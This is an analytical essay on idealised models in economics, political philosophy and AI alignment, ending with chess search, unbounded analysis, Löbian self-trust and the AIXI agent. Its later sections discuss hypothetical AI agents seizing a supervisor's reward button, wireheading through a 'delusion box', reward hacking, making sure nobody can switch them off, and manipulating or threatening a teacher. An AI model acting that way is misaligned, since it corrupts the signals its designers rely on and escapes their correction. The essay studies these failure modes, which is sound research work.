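Musgrave observed that assumptions change their meaning in this way under criticism. A theorist who first thought a factor negligible may, on finding that it is not, restrict the theory to cases where the factor is absent. This is honest if she announces it. But when an assumption sets the limits of a theory, the more unrealistic the assumption is, the fewer cases the theory covers and the less significant it becomes, which undermines Friedman's dictum.

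### Pfleiderer's chameleons

The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have only a dubious connection to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how this begins. An economist, "Q", builds what Pfleiderer calls a bookshelf model, with terms that seem to refer to real things and assumptions just plausible enough not to be dismissed immediately. Q may only want to find out what follows from them. Other people then write that "Q shows that X" without mentioning the assumptions, and X enters policy debates. If someone challenges the assumptions, the model's defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that this one was only an exercise. Once the critic has gone, they go back to using X as advice.

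Pfleiderer blames several habits for this, including Friedman's rule that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions. Another is the view that all models deserve equal standing until someone has carried out a decisive empirical test. Such tests are rare in economics, and he thinks economists should first use what they already know about the world to filter out models that have no chance of being right. Otherwise they can start from the conclusion they want and look for assumptions that imply it, a practice he calls theoretical cherry picking.

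His main example concerns banks, which typically get most of their funds from debt, including deposits. After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted banks to raise more money from shareholders, who would absorb losses first. *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*, circulated by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz in 2013, starts with the conditions of the Modigliani-Miller theorem and adds a benefit from debt. People will accept a lower return on safe claims, such as bank deposits, that they can turn into cash at any time, so a bank gains by supplying as many of these as possible. The model has no taxes, no costly bankruptcies and no government guarantees that tempt banks to take risks, and its banks can manage their risks well enough to keep their debt safe. Under these assumptions, a bank's best choice is high leverage, meaning a large share of debt.

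Pfleiderer objects that this conclusion follows almost immediately from assuming that debt has a benefit and leaving out the dangers that worry regulators. He considers the conclusion useless as a guide to how much debt real banks should have.

DeAngelo and Stulz have a reasonable case too. Banks have no reason to exist in the original theorem, so it is a poor baseline for a business whose purpose is to provide safe and liquid claims. Their model isolates this purpose and shows that high leverage could arise without subsidy or recklessness, so leverage alone is not proof of either. Pfleiderer was also a party to the dispute. In 2010 he, Anat Admati, Peter DeMarzo and Martin Hellwig had argued for much higher capital requirements, partly by reasoning from Modigliani and Miller. They discussed how real banks depart from the theorem, but they were still applying an idealised model to policy.

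Like the bank model, the tax formula contains a benefit that grows with debt and no offsetting cost, so it also implies that as much debt as possible is best. Economists mostly read that result as evidence of a missing cost, but DeAngelo and Stulz offered theirs as an explanation of why banks borrow so much. They concluded that limits on leverage would make it harder for regulated banks to compete with unregulated ones. That may be true, but someone deciding on a limit also needs to know how likely banks are to fail and who would pay, and the model cannot answer either question. Their argument supports the claim that high leverage can be optimal much better than the claim in their title that it is optimal.

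### Sugden's credible worlds

One explanation of how people can learn from a model, even if they shouldn't simply apply its conclusions to the world, is that the modeller has isolated a real cause. Johann Heinrich von Thünen, a German landowner and economist, did this in 1826 by imagining a single town on a flat, uniformly fertile plain. Farmers there arrange their crops in rings around the town, because land costs more near it and transport costs more farther away. Thünen said he needed the false assumptions to see how a factor works when other causes obscure it in reality. According to Mäki, economists can use such a model to explain part of a real pattern of land use by the distance from the town, or they can use the rings as a baseline for studying the rivers, hills and other towns that Thünen left out.

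Robert Sugden thinks that many economic models do not fit this description. His 2000 article *Credible Worlds* discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing. Schelling placed two kinds of residents at random on a board. Each resident was content to stay if at least a modest share of its neighbours, such as a third, were of its own kind, and moved if not. The board soon divided into separate areas, though no resident had wanted that. Mäki lists some of what the model leaves out. In the model, moving costs nothing, all homes have the same price and no authority decides who may live where.

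Sugden argues that Schelling invented a city rather than removing details from a real one. Readers learn from it by a kind of induction, much as someone who has seen a pattern in several real cities expects it in the next. This requires the imaginary city to be credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how the world works. Sugden compares the imaginary city to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but act as people might.

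This seems a fair description of how economists reason, and it explains why they can learn from a model without being able to list every difference between it and its target. But credibility is a weak safeguard. Economists may find certain assumptions natural only because they have worked with them for years, and Pfleiderer counts the phrase "standard in the literature" among the excuses used to defend chameleons. Even a credible model supports only a modest conclusion. Schelling's model shows that segregation does not prove that people want to live apart, and Mäki notes that this could be a reason to consider housing policies that would otherwise seem to override people's wishes. But the model doesn't show how any particular city became segregated. In many American cities, governments and banks helped to separate black and white residents, and the model leaves out both.

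### Mills and Táíwò on ideal theories of justice

In 2005 the philosopher Charles Mills made a similar criticism of much of political philosophy. He objected to ideal theory, whose best-known example is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined a self-contained society in reasonably favourable conditions, whose members all comply with its principles of justice. The assumption of full compliance works like an experimental control, because if everyone obeys the rules, any difference between two imagined societies must come from the rules.

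Mills held that such theories conceal oppression. They not only omit slavery, colonialism and the subordination of women, he argued, but also describe people and institutions as if none of this had happened. In his view, representing the family as ideal or ignoring centuries of white supremacy could not serve the interests of women or people of colour. He concluded that philosophers who work this way help to keep unjust arrangements in place, whether they mean to or not.

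Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò shares Mills's aims but thinks Mills has blamed the wrong thing. In *Uncommon Features*, Táíwò (2022) distinguishes a model from a model-to-world inference, a conclusion that someone draws from the model about the world or about what to do. A philosopher may build a model to describe a society, to predict what will happen in it, to guide action or to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Readers are entitled to treat an omission as a claim that the omitted thing is unimportant only when the model is meant to describe. Engineers, for instance, use a model of flowing liquids in which particles move along a hexagonal grid, without concluding that real molecules move this way.

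The philosopher Leif Hancox-Li discusses a social example. Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor simulated researchers who bargain over joint work and learn from what has worked before. When they divided the population into a majority and a minority, the majority came to demand more from minority partners, and minority members came to prefer working with one another or alone. This is consistent with the finding that women in several fields prefer to collaborate with women. The simulation leaves out everything that women learn about gender before they become researchers. Hancox-Li argues that if leaving this out amounted to denying it, every model in social science would be open to Mills's criticism.

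Táíwò also has a counterexample to the idea that ideal theory favours the powerful. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu proposed a democracy based on consensus instead of competing parties. He drew largely on Ashanti history but meant the proposal for postcolonial African societies in general. He had to idealise because no theory could follow the history of every group on such a diverse continent. A theory that does not mention particular ethnic groups might also serve minorities well in a country such as Nigeria, where, as Táíwò notes, explicit appeals to ethnicity have driven conflict.

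Táíwò suggests that the harm Mills describes may have another source. Perhaps philosophy attracts people who are unlikely to study oppression and who also happen to like ideal theory. In that case, giving up ideal theory would not make them study oppression.

This reply answers the claim that idealisation is harmful in itself, but it leaves much of Mills's complaint unanswered. A society in which nobody has ever suffered racial discrimination needs no measures to make up for past discrimination, and a philosopher could correctly say so. Someone who concludes from this that a real country should abolish such measures has made a bad inference, as Táíwò would say. Mills could answer that an ideal of justice invites that inference in a way that a hexagonal grid does not, because people are supposed to judge their institutions by the ideal and move towards it. Even a sound ideal can mislead them,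 since making an unjust society more like the ideal in one respect may make that society worse.

Táíwò grants that a theorist's choice of what to leave out influences later work. He proposes pairing ideal theories with others that deal directly with oppression, and teaching philosophers more about oppression. Whether this would be enough depends on how easily people can learn to draw better inferences from the same models, a question he says political philosophers have hardly studied.

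Musgrave's distinction makes part of the dispute easier to settle. Rawls presented full compliance as a first step. He called the problems of societies where people do not comply the pressing and urgent ones, but thought philosophers needed the ideal theory before they could deal with them systematically. Mills complained that Rawls and his followers then wrote very little about racial justice. This complaint is about the missing second step, so readers can check it against what Rawls and his followers published, whatever they think of the first step.

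## How ignoring limits on computation shows what is not yet understood

Computer scientists sometimes ask how they would solve a problem if their computer had unlimited speed and memory. This false assumption removes much of what makes programming difficult, but some problems remain unsolved even then, which suggests that they need something other than speed. The usual illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe claimed to have proved that no machine could play it, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

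### Poe's proof that machines cannot play chess

In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess by itself. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836 that a man was hiding inside. He was right, and some of his evidence was good. He noticed, for example, that the Turk rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious, presumably because the man had no time to work the eyes while thinking.

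Poe also claimed that a "mathematical demonstration" ruled out a chess-playing machine. He argued that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no particular reply follows from the first move. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, he added, its opponent's choices would keep interrupting them.

The website History of Information points out that Poe was comparing the Turk with Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, which could only compute tables. It could not use the result of one operation to choose the next, which Babbage's later Analytical Engine was meant to do. Poe's argument is fairly good if all machines are like the Difference Engine. Otherwise it fails, because a machine can play without predicting its opponent's move if it has a reply to every possible move.

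### Shannon's perfect player

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) explained how a computer could find such answers. The rules limit how long a game can last, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In principle, a program can therefore list all its legal moves, all the replies to each, and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards from there.

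Suppose that White has two moves, A and B, that Black has two replies to each, and that the game then ends. A win for White counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Result if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Black will choose the lower number in each row, and White should choose the row in which that number is highest:

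max(min(+1, −1), min(0, +1)) = max(−1, 0) = 0

So White plays B and gets at least a draw. In a longer game, the program repeats this step at each level of the tree, starting from the final positions. This procedure is called minimax, and a program that completes it always wins from a winning position and never loses from a drawn one.

Shannon also worked out why nobody could run it. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first move. This is true but a great understatement. 10¹²⁰ microseconds are 10¹¹⁴ seconds, and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the machine would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. (Shannon had rounded 30 × 30 up to 1,000. With 900, there are about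 10¹¹⁸ lines and the search takes 5 × 10¹⁰⁴ years.)

Claude Shannon considered a dictionary listing the right move for every chess position. It would be far smaller than a list of every line of play, because many lines lead to the same position, but it would still have about 10⁴³ entries. At one entry per microsecond, a computer would take about 3 × 10²⁹ years just to read it.

### From perfect play to good play

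In the rest of the paper, Shannon looked for a program that would play reasonably well. It would search only a few moves ahead and then estimate who was winning. A queen might count as 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program could apply minimax to these estimates just as it would to wins and losses.

Perfect play did not help Shannon estimate how good a position is, because a perfect player does not need such estimates. To such a player, all winning positions are equally good, whether the player is one pawn ahead or can checkmate on the next move. Shannon joked that two players with unlimited intellects would look at the board, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

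Even a search of three moves by each side involved about 10⁹ positions, or more than 16 minutes per move at one position per microsecond. The search could also stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last move captures a queen, the program scores the position as a queen ahead, although the opponent is about to recapture. Shannon therefore preferred programs that follow only promising moves and stop in quiet positions. He called these type B and the exhaustive kind type A. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better search methods made type A programs stronger.

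One of those methods was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice. In the example above, a program that examines B first knows that it can get a draw. If it then finds a reply to A that wins for Black, it does not need to look at Black's other reply. When the program examines moves in the best possible order, pruning reduces a search of three moves by each side from 729 million final positions to about 54,000. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

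Poe had a second argument. The Turk sometimes lost, and he thought that a real machine would always win, because beating every opponent requires no principle beyond the one needed to beat a single opponent. Shannon called this a non sequitur. For one thing, perfect play might lead only to a draw. But Poe was nearly right about the principle, since perfect play is easier to specify than good play. His mistake was to forget how much computation perfect play would take, so he ignored limits on computation without realising it.

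### The argument for unbounded analysis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess story to defend a method of research in *Unbounded analysis*. An unbounded solution, in his terms, is a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited. Poe did not have one for chess, and Shannon did. Yudkowsky thinks that alignment researchers are mostly in Poe's position and should look for unbounded solutions to parts of their problem first. His argument has roughly these steps:

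1. Any program that solves a problem on a real computer also solves it on an unlimited one, which can run the same program and leave its extra power unused.
2. A problem with no unbounded solution therefore has no practical solution either.
3. Similarly, anyone who can state a practical solution can state an unbounded one. Someone who cannot state an unbounded solution cannot state a practical one.
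4. Someone in that position is confused about what kind of work the solution has to do.
5. Looking for an unbounded solution is a good way to become less confused.

The first three steps are close to logical truths as long as removing the limits doesn't change the problem, but sometimes it does. For example, banks protect messages with codes that would take an eavesdropper an enormous amount of time to break. If the eavesdropper also gets an unlimited computer, many of these codes stop working, and a problem with a good practical solution becomes harder. So the extra power must go only to the program that is supposed to solve the problem. Yudkowsky makes this restriction when he discusses ideal agents, whose environments must not have unlimited computing power.

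The fourth step is about knowledge and does not follow from the others. People can be unable to state a program for reasons other than confusion. They may lack information, as when someone asks for a program that prints the contents of a sealed letter. The job may be clear but very long, like turning a country's tax law into code. Or the problem may have no solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That problem is clearly defined, even though no ordinary computer, however fast, can solve it.

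If researchers have the information, would accept the labour and know of no proof of impossibility, confusion becomes a more likely explanation for their failure. Poe, for example, knew the rules of chess and had all the information he needed, but he did not see that a machine could go through alternative moves. The fourth step seems reasonable as a diagnosis to consider, though not as a rule.

Yudkowsky argues that confusions are easiest to see in simple settings. Shannon's outline of a chess program would have taught Poe more than the code of Deep Blue, which was full of complications. A complete specification also prevents people from changing their minds about what they meant. When critics described how AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation, would misbehave, nobody could reply that its inventor had intended something else. But nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computation,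 so mistakes that a test would reveal may survive.

Yudkowsky suggests that Shannon succeeded where Poe failed mainly because Turing, Alonzo Church and others had meanwhile clarified what computation is. This is plausible, but Babbage apparently got past Poe's objection without their theory, by designing machinery. The Library of America (2018) notes that Babbage reaffirmed his belief in game-playing machines in his 1864 autobiography and later sketched one for noughts and crosses.

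### Programs that nobody wrote

Machine learning looks like a counterexample, because it produces working programs that nobody could have written in advance and that their makers only partly understand. For example, nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a cat in a photograph. Engineers instead take a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and change those numbers little by little to reduce its errors on labelled photographs.

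Nate Soares (2015) has a reply in *MIRI's Approach*. The engineers could state the training procedure, and it has an unbounded version, which is to try every program up to a certain length and trust those that have done best so far, giving more weight to simple ones. Soares, who was then MIRI's director, imagined an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Programmers know how to write a program that would become very good at answering, given enough computing power. In a footnote, he described deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a tool for exactly such problems, which people could already solve by brute force, but only in principle.

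Soares also put answering questions about a conversation in this class, though in 2015 practical programs were still bad at it. Later work supports him, as developers have built systems that converse well, largely by training networks to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic checks score highly.

But if trying every program counts as an unbounded solution, people can have one without understanding much. Someone in Poe's day could have proposed building every possible arrangement of gears up to a certain size, letting them play chess against one another and keeping the winner. That proposal would have passed Yudkowsky's test even if the person making it had never thought of a game tree. (Shannon mentioned a modest version of this idea, in which a second program would adjust the values the first gave to the pieces so that it won more games, but he thought the known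 methods were not very practical.) So an unbounded solution of this type shows that people can say what counts as success, but they may not understand anything else about the problem.

The argument is therefore strongest where nobody can give an adequate score. Soares's example is a Jupiter-sized computer with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. A brute-force search would find programs that predict what the computer's sensors will report. But nothing in those programs would be labelled "carbon atom", so the computer could not look inside a prediction and count the diamond. The programmers might ask a supervisor to press a button whenever the computer seems to be doing well, and use the presses as a score. Then the plan with the highest score could be to seize the button, which is the same reason Soares's box has to be indestructible.

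In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, the reader jacob_cannell objected to the search for in-principle solutions. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, in which engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment. He thought safety could work the same way if developers tested weak systems and gradually scaled up the safest designs. Soares answered that the builders of expert systems, collections of hand-written rules popular in the 1970s, could have defended their ad hoc methods with the same argument. Judea Pearl and others then found a general way to reason about uncertainty with networks of probabilities. Cannell replied that Pearl's networks had replaced hand-written rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, whereas neural networks were replacing them almost everywhere.

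Soares wondered whether cannell expected a future programmer to explain an AI's picture of the world as "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Programmers now would say something close to that. So far, cannell has been closer to right about how to build capable systems. The diamond example, however, is about whether a system pursues what its makers want or only what they can score, and a good score does not show which.

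### An agent that approves its own successor

Yudkowsky names two ways an unbounded analysis can fail. The first is to assume away the hard part of the problem. His example is an agent that can build its own replacement, perhaps an improved version of itself. The problem is to determine when the agent should trust its replacement to pursue the same goals.

An agent with unlimited computing power could decide whether to approve a successor by simulating it exactly and checking that the results are good, but only if the agent is larger than the successor. Each agent could then approve only something smaller than itself, which is useless for studying improvement. This method also avoids the difficult part of the problem, which is general reasoning about the successor.

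Yudkowsky proposes saying exactly what went wrong and turning it into a requirement for the next attempt. The first agent must now approve its successor without knowing every action the successor will take. Similarly, the designers of the chess program Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did, but they had good reasons to expect it to win.

The next model gives both agents an unlimited ability to search for proofs. The successor will take an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. The first agent might then reason that whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe. Suppose that both use the same logical system T, which is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic. Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The first agent needs to prove

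□φ → φ

for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. The first agent therefore cannot trust its successor's proofs in advance and would have to find each of them itself. It can prove that a sufficiently weaker system is trustworthy, but then every agent in the series must reason with a weaker system than the one before.

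The model of proof-searching agents is more instructive than the exact simulation, though no more realistic. The simulation accidentally removed the problem, while the proof-searching agents still face an obstacle that their designers could not easily get around. Yudkowsky admits that the obstacle may come from using logic and might not affect agents that reason with probabilities, but he says that critics should then show how probabilities solve the problem.

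Critics raised this possibility in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer thought that a system could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use, and would then probably have no such difficulty. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of this and pointed out that people more or less trust themselves. He wanted a formal account of how they do it. He granted that real systems would use rules of thumb, but thought that a rule of thumb approximating an unworkable method would probably not work well either.

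Another reviewer suggested an easier solution, in which the designers would give the first agent extra axioms stating that its successor's system could be trusted, and do the same for as many later generations as they liked. Soares thought this would ease the difficulty without addressing its cause. He was using the agents' trouble with self-reference to find gaps in the theory of reasoning, and did not plan to run them.

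It is hard to tell from the model alone whether this trouble reveals a gap in the theory of reasoning or only a fact about formal proof. Yudkowsky's challenge to critics is fair within limits, but a developer whose system never relies on proofs has little reason to take it up. MIRI's own researchers did take it up, and by 2016 they were working on probabilistic methods that avoid the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Soares reported some success.

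### Hiding the problem in an undefined term

The second failure is to put the hard part into a term that nobody knows how to compute. Yudkowsky imagines a paper about an ideal chess player that always picks the move m with the greatest "ideal goodness", G(m). The formula looks precise, but the paper never explains how to compute G. A programmer following it could write the code that reads the opponent's moves and draws the board, using random numbers for G in the meantime, but she could not replace those numbers with real values.

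Researchers can specify an ideal agent with unlimited computation if its only contact with the world is through its senses and actions. They have no such specification for an agent that can also take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head. Adding a term R for the value of everything the agent's actions do to the agent itself is not an unbounded solution without a method for computing R, although it looks like one.

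Outlining the program on a whiteboard will reveal an undefined term, but not a hard part that the author has assumed away. The agent that simulates its successor, for example, has a perfectly clear program, and only someone who remembers what the researchers wanted to learn will see its fault. Yudkowsky suggests treating a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of either failure. This may help an honest author, but readers cannot check how easy the paper was to write.

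### Wentworth's defence and the replies

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, John Wentworth (2020) defends assuming unlimited computing power as a way to plan research. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles plans the route first and hardly worries about petrol stations, because they are everywhere. Wentworth argues that alignment researchers can likewise treat computing power and data as plentiful, because both are growing quickly. With enough of both, people know in principle how to make the best possible predictions from a set of data. He therefore asks what would still go wrong if an AI system predicted that well, and expects the remaining problems to be the hard ones. Because he also assumes unlimited data, people who merely lack information are less likely to be counted as confused.

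Chess shows a weakness in Wentworth's standard, which counts a problem as easy if unlimited computing power would solve it. Chess was easy by that standard in 1950, but no likely growth in hardware will make a search of 10¹⁰⁶ years practical, and programmers needed decades of new ideas to do without one. They were in much the same situation as Wentworth's driver with an electric car, who would have to plan the trip around charging stations.

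In a reply, Donald Hobson gave a different reason for assuming unlimited computing power: it lets researchers solve one part of a problem before the rest. He also thought that good practical algorithms usually approach some simple ideal, such as minimax, as their resources grow, so the ideal is a sensible place to start.

John Maxwell objected that some problems might appear only when resources are unlimited. Wentworth's ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Some researchers worry that a few of these programs would contain intelligent beings who distort the predictions for their own purposes. Existing algorithms do not have this problem. It is unclear whether any predictor would develop it with enough computing power, or whether it is specific to Solomonoff induction.

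Wentworth accepted the point. He answered that a problem is not hard just because one algorithm with unlimited computing power runs into it, since researchers may use a different algorithm. They don't have to use the unlimited computing power they are allowed, so removing the limit can never make a problem harder. A problem is a good candidate for a hard one only when nobody knows any solution, even with unlimited resources. This claim is safer than saying that whatever goes wrong with Solomonoff induction must be hard, but it is more difficult to support, because researchers have to consider every approach they can think of and may still have missed one.

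Another commenter on Soares's essay agreed that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, but thought that researchers who assume it might focus on the wrong questions. Soares had asked how the diamond-making computer could keep its goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. The commenter suspected that this puzzle arises from imagining a computer with a single true model of the world, whereas a limited system would keep several models of varying detail and switch between them as needed. Its designers would have to make sure that "carbon atom" referred to the same things in each model, which they might well learn to do in the course of ordinary AI development.

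Cannell gave the example of simulating an infinite universe. A programmer with unlimited computing power might try to calculate all of it. Some video games calculate only what the player can see, so the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the world. Someone who never had to limit computation would have little reason to think of this method.

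## AIXI, an optimal agent with unlimited computation, and what it leaves out

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns to collect reward in a world it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define precisely. He offered AIXI as a possible definition.

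### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, such as a movement of a robot's arm. The environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The interaction ends after m cycles, and the agent's task is to maximise the total reward.

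AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment. It keeps a program if, given the agent's past actions, the program outputs exactly the observations and rewards that the agent has received. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This extends Solomonoff induction to environments that respond to the agent's actions.

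AIXI always has infinitely many programs left, but suppose there are only two, and the agent can pull lever A or lever B.

| Program | Length | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | 3 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Jackpot | 5 bits | 0.5 | 1 |

The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after dividing by their sum. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B, so AIXI pulls A. With ten cycles left, pulling A every time gives 5. A single pull of B would show which program is right. If Dud is right, the agent has wasted one turn and gets 4.5 from the other nine. If Jackpot is right, the agent stays with B and gets 10. The average is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, so AIXI tries B without needing a separate rule for when to experiment.

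Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole model in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each max and Σ give what it ranges over. It is easiest to read the formula from the right.

- U is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the output of program q when U feeds it the agent's actions.
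- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output one particular sequence of observations and rewards.
- The square bracket contains the reward still to come in that sequence.
- Each remaining Σ adds up the results for everything the environment might return in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for that cycle.
- "Arg max" means the action that produces the maximum, and not the maximum itself.

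AIXI plans by alternating between maximising over its own actions and averaging over the environment's possible replies. This resembles Shannon's minimax procedure for chess, except that Shannon's program assumes the worst reply.

Nobody can compute AIXI exactly. There are infinitely many programs, and the only general way to find out whether one fits the agent's history is to run it. Some programs will run forever without producing the next output, and Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no method can always identify them. A computer could get closer to the right values by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but nobody could tell how close its estimates were. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "only limit-computable" and regards it as a definition more than an algorithm. He also designed a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of up to l bits and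 limits each to a time t. Its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l, so a limit of 100 bits would already take about 10³⁰ times t.

### Seizing control of the reward

The formula contains the rewards the agent receives, but nothing about what its designers meant by them. This is why Soares's diamond-making computer might seize its supervisor's button. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) points out that an agent with enough hypotheses may consider one in which its reward is whatever number a teacher enters at a keyboard, and another in which only satisfying the teacher brings reward. The agent would benefit from trying to seize the keyboard to find out which is right, as AIXI tried lever B.

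Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument exact in 2011 with an imaginary "delusion box", which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises. An agent that uses the box can rewrite its own observations and so give itself the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward, less than 1, that it can expect without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most

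rP + (1 − P)

because the reward can never exceed 1 even if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. By exploring, the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes, and it will then choose the box. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a small grid world with a tile that works this way. An agent that steps on it can alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶.

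Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it by splitting the observed reward into two parts. If s is the state of the world, u(s) its true value to the designers and d the effect of any tampering, the agent observes

r = d(u(s))

A reward maximiser can increase r by improving s or by changing d, and it has no preference between the two. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but measures the wrong thing. If a robot gets a point for each piece of litter it collects, emptying the bin and collecting the same litter again is ordinary reward hacking, while changing the counter is wireheading. Designers can deal with the emptied bin by specifying the reward better, but to prevent wireheading they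 have to keep the agent from controlling the counter.

Hutter guessed in 2012 that an AIXI robot would probably not hack its reward, because it would die soon afterwards and so collect little more reward, although he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. He listed manipulating or threatening the teacher as a possibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable agent would first secure its electricity and spare parts and make sure that nobody could switch it off. Both conclusions are compatible with the formula, but they rest on different assumptions about whether the agent could survive its own tampering, which depends on the environment. The formula therefore gives the agent a motive to seize its reward, but we cannot predict from the formula alone what a particular agent would do.

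An agent may still have a motive to tamper with its sensors when its designers replace the reward with a goal they write down. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI in this way, so that the agent maximises a utility function of its whole history. But that history consists of the agent's actions and what its sensors report, so tampering with the sensors could still increase its utility.

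### The choice of reference machine

AIXI depends on the choice of universal machine U, although Hutter described it as a universal theory without adjustable parameters. The choice affects a program's length, much as the length of a text depends on the language. Suppose that another universal machine needs 4 more bits for Dud but no more for Jackpot. Their lengths are now 7 and 5 bits, their weights 1/128 and 1/32, and their shares 0.2 and 0.8. With the same experience and one cycle left, AIXI now pulls B.

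The choice of universal machine hardly matters for a system that only predicts. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it is given a translator program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant. The number of mistakes on a computable sequence also changes by at most a constant. The data keep arriving whatever the system predicts, and they eventually outweigh the initial bias from the choice of machine.

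Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bias can keep it away from the evidence that would correct it. This can happen in the lever example if we add a third program to the original machine: Trap, in which A pays 0.5 but a single pull of B ends all reward. If Trap has 5 bits, the shares of Dud, Jackpot and Trap are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With m cycles left, always pulling A gives m/2, and trying B gives an average of m/2 − 1/3, so AIXI will never try B, however large m is. All three programs predict the same reward from A, so pulling A never changes their weights.

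Leike and Hutter generalised this with what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. They showed that for any computable policy, however poor, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it, because AIXI expects that deviating would probably end all future reward. AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects to earn less than some small reward ε by following it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, AIXI gives a probability of about 99 per cent to losing all future reward if it deviates. The machine looks only slightly biased by the usual standard, because it can run the ordinary machine's programs with a translator of only about 7 bits. In one of their examples, AIXI could be stuck with a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the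 others wrong. It would then score 1/3, although random guessing would score 1/2.

They also constructed an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. Their machine combines the agent's actions with a random string, so on average no action makes a difference. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

These results undermine the main arguments that AIXI is optimal. One argument used a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's reward across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but only if the test uses the same machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the lowest possible on a test built on another. They also showed that, with some choice of machine for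 the test, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

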